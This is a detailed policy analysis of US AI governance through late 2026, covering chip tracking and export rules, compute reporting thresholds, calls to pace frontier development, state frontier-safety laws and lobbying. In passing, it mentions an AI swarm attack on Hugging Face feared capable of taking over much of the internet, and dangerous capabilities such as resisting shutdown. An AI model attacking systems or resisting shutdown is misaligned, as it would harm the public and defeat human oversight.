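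The method looks cheap. According to Transformer, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that the software update might cost less than $1 million. They also expect the system to need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than 0.3% of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips with a cooperative owner, which does not test how well it would resist a smuggler with a laboratory.

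### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. The original Senate text, US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exports them or transfers them abroad. It does not prescribe a method. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The department could keep a register of each chip's location and user.

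The deadline was an early point of dispute. Redesigning a chip usually takes two or three years, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought companies might need as little as six months to activate features already in Nvidia's chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) extended the deadline to a year and changed the requirement from chips "outfitted with" a security mechanism to chips "secured by" one. The new wording would probably make it easier to comply with software alone.

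The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. In early December 2026, it was awaiting a final vote as part of the defence bill, as were the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. Asianet Newsable links the bill to a congressional report which concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

Eastland says the cleared measure would require exported chips to have either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion. If the final text offers that choice, the measure's effectiveness will depend largely on the Commerce Department's rules. A signed reply to an outside server is hard to fake, but an inventory compiled by the chips' owner relies on the owner to report accurately.

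Supporters also see a benefit for honest buyers, because a government that can check on chips after a sale has less reason to refuse the sale. The 2025 bill would have the department recommend each year whether to ease access for countries whose chips carry approved security mechanisms.

### Nvidia's change of position

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a review of whether they were feasible. An industry group that included Nvidia had described tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia said it did not put secret tracking devices in its products.

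On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by US officials. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, the middle estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000.

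Customers install the software on their own servers, and it sends Nvidia data on each chip's condition and use. Nvidia developed it to estimate location partly from network delays, so the claim that tracking might be infeasible now looks much weaker. But Nvidia has shown that it can track the chips of customers who cooperate, and the Chip Security Act is aimed at those who do not. When the software was optional, the technology journalist Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that anyone diverting chips could decline to use it. The new requirement removes that option for neoclouds, but not for a distributor that resells chips and disappears.

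The software also gives weaker evidence for older chips such as the H100 and H200, because it can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how audits would check location. Since the requirement is company policy, Nvidia can relax it once Congress loses interest, which is a good reason to want the law as well.

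### Chips that enforce rules themselves

Officials can use location verification to learn that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working. Some researchers want chips to slow down or stop working when their owner breaks a rule.

In the simplest version, each chip needs a digital permit for a limited amount of computing. The chip counts its operations and requests a new permit when the old one runs out. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would use up a permit for 10^21 operations in about 29 days. The issuer would refuse to renew the permit of a chip that had failed its location check, so a smuggled chip would become useless within about a month.

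A more ambitious version would enforce rules about what the chips are used for, for example by blocking a chip's use in a very large training run without approval. The chip would need to identify the run it was part of, even if the developer split that run into pieces that looked harmless. It would also have to let an inspector verify this without revealing trade secrets.

Many modern chips can already prove their identity and refuse software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. But nobody has shown that a full system of such controls would withstand a government that owned thousands of the chips and could take them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey, found that chips that meter their own use were not yet good enough for the treaties that rely on them. The 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department a year to study ways of verifying a chip's workload and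 of changing how an illegally obtained chip works, including what it would cost to defeat these methods. The department could then require, within two more years, any methods it judged appropriate.

One serious objection to this idea is security. Whoever could refuse permits could shut down data centres around the world, so criminals and hostile governments would try hard to steal the signing key or bribe the staff who controlled it. An ordinary fault in the permit system could also stop chips that hospitals and banks rely on. Giving several independent organisations a share of the key, and slowing chips instead of stopping them, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

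The other objection is that foreign buyers may fear Washington would turn off their chips during a trade dispute. No technical design can rule that out if American officials decide who gets a permit. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no "kill switches" or backdoors, and argued that both are bad ideas. If distrust led buyers to switch to Huawei, the United States would lose sales and the ability to track the chips. This objection is much weaker against location checks, because a server that measures a delay doesn't read the owner's data or control the chip.

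### Customer checks by cloud providers

These location checks can't show who is renting a chip, since a rented chip can stay at its licensed location. To find out who is using it, a government has to rely on the data centre's knowledge of its customers. A cloud provider would record a customer's name, address, owners and means of payment, verify them against official documents, and refuse service if they did not match. Banks already run similar checks to prevent money laundering.

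In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, make foreign resellers do the same, and report customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on Trump's January 2021 order on identity checks and Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposal stalled.

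Renting computing power became a common way around the sales ban. An export rule of October 2023 covered advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the user received no physical goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

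### The interim rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department released an interim rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

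At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run needs. It is also well below the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The following examples show how the new limit works, counting each H100 as 15,830 TPP.

| What the Chinese company rents | TPP | Licence under the new limit? |
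|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one data centre | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s at one data centre | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked data centres | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 700 H100s at each of ten separate data centres | 11.1 million at each | No |
| 5,000 H100s used only to recommend products to shoppers | 79.2 million | No, if the exporter notifies the bureau |

Data centres count as linked if they share work as a single system. The fourth arrangement would therefore be little use for training one large model, which needs thousands of chips communicating constantly. It would work much better for running finished models, since each site can answer different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training models more than running them.

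Exporters have to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit also covers computing power for an intermediary that trains or provides models for a Chinese company. If a data centre operator refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. This is a sensible way to discourage deliberate ignorance, but an exporter in California still can do little to check what an operator in Johor tells it about a customer's customer.

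A data centre that starts renting Chinese companies more computing power than the limit needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years ago. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule's separate licence requirement for chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries applies regardless of who will use them. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

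Megaspeed's reported rentals to Alibaba would probably have needed a licence under this rule. If each chip and its share of the servers cost $50,000, $4.6 billion would buy 92,000 chips, more than 120 times the limit. Before November 2026 it was much less clear whether such rentals broke the law. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already covered some of them, including cases where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited violators to report themselves. Nvidia has warned neoclouds to keep Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have a fair complaint, and may trust the bureau's next assurance less.

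The rule may also go beyond the bureau's legal powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. The AI OVERWATCH Act's provisions on remote access could supply part of the missing authority if the defence bill passes, and Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the rule.

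The rule appears to leave chip rentals inside the United States unrestricted. WilmerHale describes it as applying to hardware sent to a foreign country, so it would not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The stalled 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer. Kasanmascheff reports that the Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access that could seriously threaten national security.

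## Reporting and limiting large training runs

Export controls restrict who can use American chips abroad, but they leave an American company free to train any model it likes in its own data centres. Several proposals would also govern these companies through their use of computing power. The mildest would require developers to report large training runs. Stricter ones would require them to register the runs, get permission for them or keep them below a fixed size.

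| Rule | What the developer must do | Who can stop the run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell the government about the run and its safety tests | Nobody, under this rule alone | US executive order of October 2023; EU AI Act |
| Registration | Enter the run in an official register before it starts | Nobody, if the entry is complete | A national registry of large models, proposed in 2023 |
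| Permission | Convince an authority that the run is safe enough | The authority | The conditional AI safety treaty |
| Cap | Keep every run below a set amount of compute | Nobody may approve a larger run | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty |

Registration differs from reporting mainly in who can help enforce it. If every large run needed a registration number, a cloud company could refuse to host any run that lacked one.

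Some of the proposed caps are very low. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to exceed 10^23 FLOP, and nobody to exceed 2.5 × 10^25. The campaign group PauseAI puts its threshold for regulation at 10^25. By outside estimates, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 a few years later. Bilge's rules would have barred private companies from training GPT-3. A government adopting them now would have to decide what to do about the many larger models already in use.

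### The 10^26 reporting duty

The United States had a reporting duty for about a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. As LawAI summarises the order, developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

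1. their training of such models, including plans for it, and how they protected it
2. who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
3. how the models performed in red-teaming

The legal basis was apparently section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Critics objected that the act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. In its memo, LawAI calls these arguments legally dubious, but says it is unusual to use section 705 in peacetime to demand reports indefinitely.

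The department began requiring reports by late January 2024 without publishing the details. In September the bureau proposed a formal rule. It would have required companies to declare each quarter any covered run or cluster they had under way or planned within six months, and to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never finished the rule.

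The reporting duty set no safety standard and gave officials no power to stop a run. It was useful as an early warning, but the government published none of the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned from them. A president could revive the duty without a new law only if section 705 were in effect, and the renewal Biden relied on ran only to September 2025. The EU AI Act's notification duty, which starts at 10^25 FLOP, has a firmer legal basis because it is in a statute.

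### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

| Years later | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
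| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of slightly less than three each year. The range around their estimate was wide.

The change affects enforcement as well as the law's coverage. With 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for its V3 model, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost four years if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 52 days. With sixfold annual improvement, they would need less than a week.

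Regulating only the leading developers requires raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but covering every model as capable as today's requires lowering it, so no single threshold can do both.

Efficiency gains also weaken a cap on training runs. If a government capped runs at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency tripled every year, after three years the best permitted model would be as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. To keep capabilities from rising, the government would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year.

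#### Compute spent after initial training

Developers also use a growing amount of compute for later training and for letting a finished model reason at length before it answers. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for later training. It exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if the law counts both. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include later training and use.

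A count of training compute leaves out the reasoning a model does when it is used, since most of that happens after training. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it writes, so an answer with a million tokens of reasoning needs a thousand times as much computation as one with a thousand. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, although the model's training compute is the same.

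#### Proposed fixes

The simplest fix is to let officials change the threshold. The EU AI Act and Biden's order both allowed this, as did SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Other proposals would use additional measures alongside compute, but each has a drawback. The number of parameters mostly rises with compute and is harder to monitor, there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and developers struggle to predict a model's capabilities before training it.

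A regulator could instead set limits on measured capability. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed basing common thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better methods. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also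 cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculated them on internal code.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By mid-2026 he and many others in the industry thought differently.

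In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324, including Pachocki's and Amodei's. The tools are meant to make it possible to slow down later. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and it would require nothing of any company. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan support preparing the option to slow down through steps that would have little downside if the danger proved exaggerated.

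Amodei went further on 12 September. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then setting common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

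The second step may break antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing to slow down their products. LawAI suggests a possible solution in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Such an agreement could set a pace for increases in the size of training runs. Trump would have to approve it, and he rejected Amodei's call within two days.

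In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into principles for a law. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, but he gives no values for the thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety could not train or deploy the model.

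If a company produces such a model every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most a third to a half. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the company could keep working with its previous model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Common Dreams also quotes two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who object to judging models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval.

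Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders's press release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company.

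The definition would be hard to apply. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary in which it also covers systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A developer might reasonably dispute whether its current model already qualifies. The temporary pause avoids some of this difficulty because it would not require proof that a system was superintelligent. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing the Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January.

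### How officials could verify a limit

For a limit on compute, inspectors could draw up a balance like the one the IAEA uses for plutonium:

unexplained compute = compute the chips could perform − declared training − use by customers − other declared work

A company with 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If it declares 2 × 10^26 for training, 3 × 10^26 for customers and no other work, 1.3 × 10^26 is unexplained, enough for a hidden run above the old reporting threshold. Inspectors could check customer use against bills and the total against electricity records. But if they overestimated the chips' average speed by a quarter, that error could account for the whole gap. The method would therefore expose a large secret programme more reliably than a single run just over that threshold.

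Amodei's waiting period would be harder to check because a company might be able to breach it without using an unusual amount of computing. Inspectors would have to know which model each research team was using, and for what. Embedded evaluators could examine access logs and talk to staff, if companies let them. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the leading companies have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found the pace of capability improvement at Anthropic had nearly doubled in a year, though the company had withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

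To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would have to both find every training run that might produce it and judge what the model could do, preferably before training ended. The limits on capability growth in the draft SAFE AI Act raise the same difficulty. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for better ways to verify limits, among other tools, but creates no duty to verify them.

### Pauses and pledges

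Companies have slowed down without a law requiring it, though usually only for weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run to tighten security, after finding that its new Astra model was very good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) credits OpenAI with an expensive decision, but adds that outside testers could not tell whether Astra was safe and OpenAI released it anyway. In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training and testing of its most capable models. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

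Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company may extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory, while smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research. Amodei admits this is far less than he wants the law to require, and calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

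Anthropic had made a firmer promise in its 2023 safety policy, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might similarly relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both exceptions apply when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but each company decided when to end its own pause.

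### Would a slowdown help rivals?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same collective action problem that Schiff did, in which no American company can slow down alone without falling behind. A binding rule would ease this problem in the United States, but it would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, so smaller rivals have reason to distrust a pace that the leaders propose. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes Trump drawing the opposite conclusion about the leaders' interests, saying that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

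Competition with China is a harder problem because delays would shrink the American lead. Epoch AI estimated that lead at about seven months on average, so a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up a fifth of it if every American company did the same. Waiting 60 to 90 days after each major model would delay American companies by three to four months a year at the old rate of two models a year. If Chinese developers kept their pace and each wait delayed American progress by its full length, the lead would disappear in about two years.

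Both assumptions are probably too pessimistic. American companies could do other work during a delay, and Chinese developers would have fewer new American methods and model outputs to copy. Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead by tightening chip controls and restricting China's remote access to data centres. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly in the ability to advance the frontier without American models to follow. These are good arguments for delays of a few months but much weaker ones for an indefinite American pause, which would eventually let China catch up unless it stopped too.

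Sanders and Casar would therefore make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of US policy, backed by export controls. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first. Thezvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show how much of his objection is about China and how much about giving up the benefits of AI.

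Beijing has shown little interest in joining on his terms. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The chip controls he supports may give American companies room to slow down, but they make it harder to persuade China to do the same.

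## Why most proposals have stalled

As of early December 2026, no US law required frontier developers to seek approval for a model, spend a set amount on safety research or limit a training run. People who follow the proposals blame congressional committees, a dispute over state laws, company money, the White House, fear of China and weak agencies. Each explanation fits only some of the cases.

### How many AI bills become law

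Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 25 US federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025, more than in any other G20 country. These laws cover AI of all kinds, and none places safety duties on frontier developers. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026*, which is selective, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images.

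The congressional figures below come from Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*, and the state figures from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

| Legislature | Period | AI bills introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | January 2025 to February 2026 | 145 | 1 | 0.7% |
| All states | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| All states | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |

Congress still had more than ten months to act on its 145 bills. But only about 2% of bills become law in a typical two-year Congress, so most of these would probably have failed whatever their subject.

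Other counts of state AI laws for 2025 are close to MultiState's. Stanford HAI counts 150, including only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 159 for 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026.

State legislators can pass AI laws when they want to. In the first half of 2026, Republican and Democratic states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots. Only California, New York and Illinois have enacted broad safety laws for frontier models. A good explanation of why most proposals have stalled has to account for this difference as well as the delays in Congress.

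### SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

California came close to a much stricter frontier law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 that February, and the legislature passed it in August. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from a database of AI laws, sets out the developer's duties in order:

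1. Before training, it protects the model from theft, builds in a way to shut it down completely and publishes a safety protocol.
2. Before release, it tests whether the model could cause critical harm, and keeps records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.
3. It may not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains.
4. From 2026, it hires an outside auditor every year.

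Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

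| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Test before release | Yes, with repeatable records | The developer describes its own approach | The developer describes its own approach |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No; the legislature's version had this duty |
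| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause or threaten serious harm | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duties to publish and report survived, but not those that could have delayed a release or forced a shutdown. Penalties changed just as much. For a model that cost $417 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed about $42 million for a first violation and $125 million for a later one.

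The text of SB 1047 requires "reasonable care", so a developer that had taken such care would have had a defence. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a comparison by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says the bill imposed strict liability, which would make a developer responsible for harm however careful it had been, but the bill's text does not support this. SB 53 dropped liability for causing harm, but California can still penalise a large developer that breaks its own published plan.

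#### The reasons the governors gave

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

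Newsom's demand for evidence explains why he signed SB 53 better than his objection to size thresholds does. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, which he vetoed, and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. After the veto he commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 largely follows it. Hochul said she weakened New York's bill so that the two states would share one standard while the federal government had none.

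Industry opposition may also help explain the outcome. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53. Companies objected most to the duties that were later dropped. This does not prove that their lobbying caused the veto, since Newsom's experts also recommended starting with disclosure.

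Some of SB 1047's lost duties have since returned in other legislation. Illinois has enacted a yearly audit requirement, and the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would require a shutdown capability. SB 1047 may have failed partly because it combined so many duties that each opponent had something to object to.

### Too many committees

The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each had an 85% chance of approving it in time and decided independently, the chance of all eight approving it would be about 27% (0.85^8). The decisions are not independent, however, because party leaders can press every chairman at once. The sponsors avoided the problem by splitting the draft into separate bills, but they then had to recombine them before a vote.

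House leaders decide which bills get a vote, so a bill can stall even after every committee has approved it. The House Science Committee approved its share of the package in the summer, but none of those bills had reached the floor by mid-September. Saxena reports that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The AI OVERWATCH Act had an even easier start, since a single committee approved it almost unanimously in January 2026, but it was still waiting for a floor vote in December.

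Committee jurisdiction may matter more in 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, which could draft a single bill covering all the subjects. But chairmen seldom want to give up the year's most prominent issue, and according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their authority.

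### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates how united the opposition was, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, the vote showed that Congress would not preempt state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them. An attempt to attach preemption to the defence bill failed later that year.

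President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and consider withholding federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

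The order may have discouraged some states. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. But Brennen found no simple pattern in which states had held back. States without new AI laws had been allotted more broadband money on average ($921 million compared with $742 million), as one would expect if the threat had worked, but adding California to the states with new laws would reverse the averages. The order exempted child safety and data centres, two of the subjects on which states were most active.

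The main argument for preemption is that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Engine, which represents startups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with customers in many states may have to follow different rules in each. That complaint is fair for laws on chatbots, hiring or insurance, but much weaker for frontier models, because only three states have broad safety laws for them, and those laws are similar and apply to companies with large revenues.

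Disagreement over preempting state laws explains much of what happened to frontier bills in Congress in 2026. Companies and many Republicans will accept federal safety duties only if state laws give way, while many Democrats will give up state laws only for stricter federal duties than Republicans will accept. Obernolte and Trahan found terms that both could sponsor, but when Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws, Obernolte did not sign on. Preemption does not explain why Congress ignored the licensing proposals of 2023, when there were hardly any state laws to preempt.

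### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million lobbying on all subjects in 2024. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), said it raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes what it considers excessive regulation, and its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had committed $65 million to its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to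 Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Such a threat can influence legislators who are never targeted, so its effect is hard to measure. Still, Wiener, who also sponsored an AI safety law, won a House seat in November 2026.

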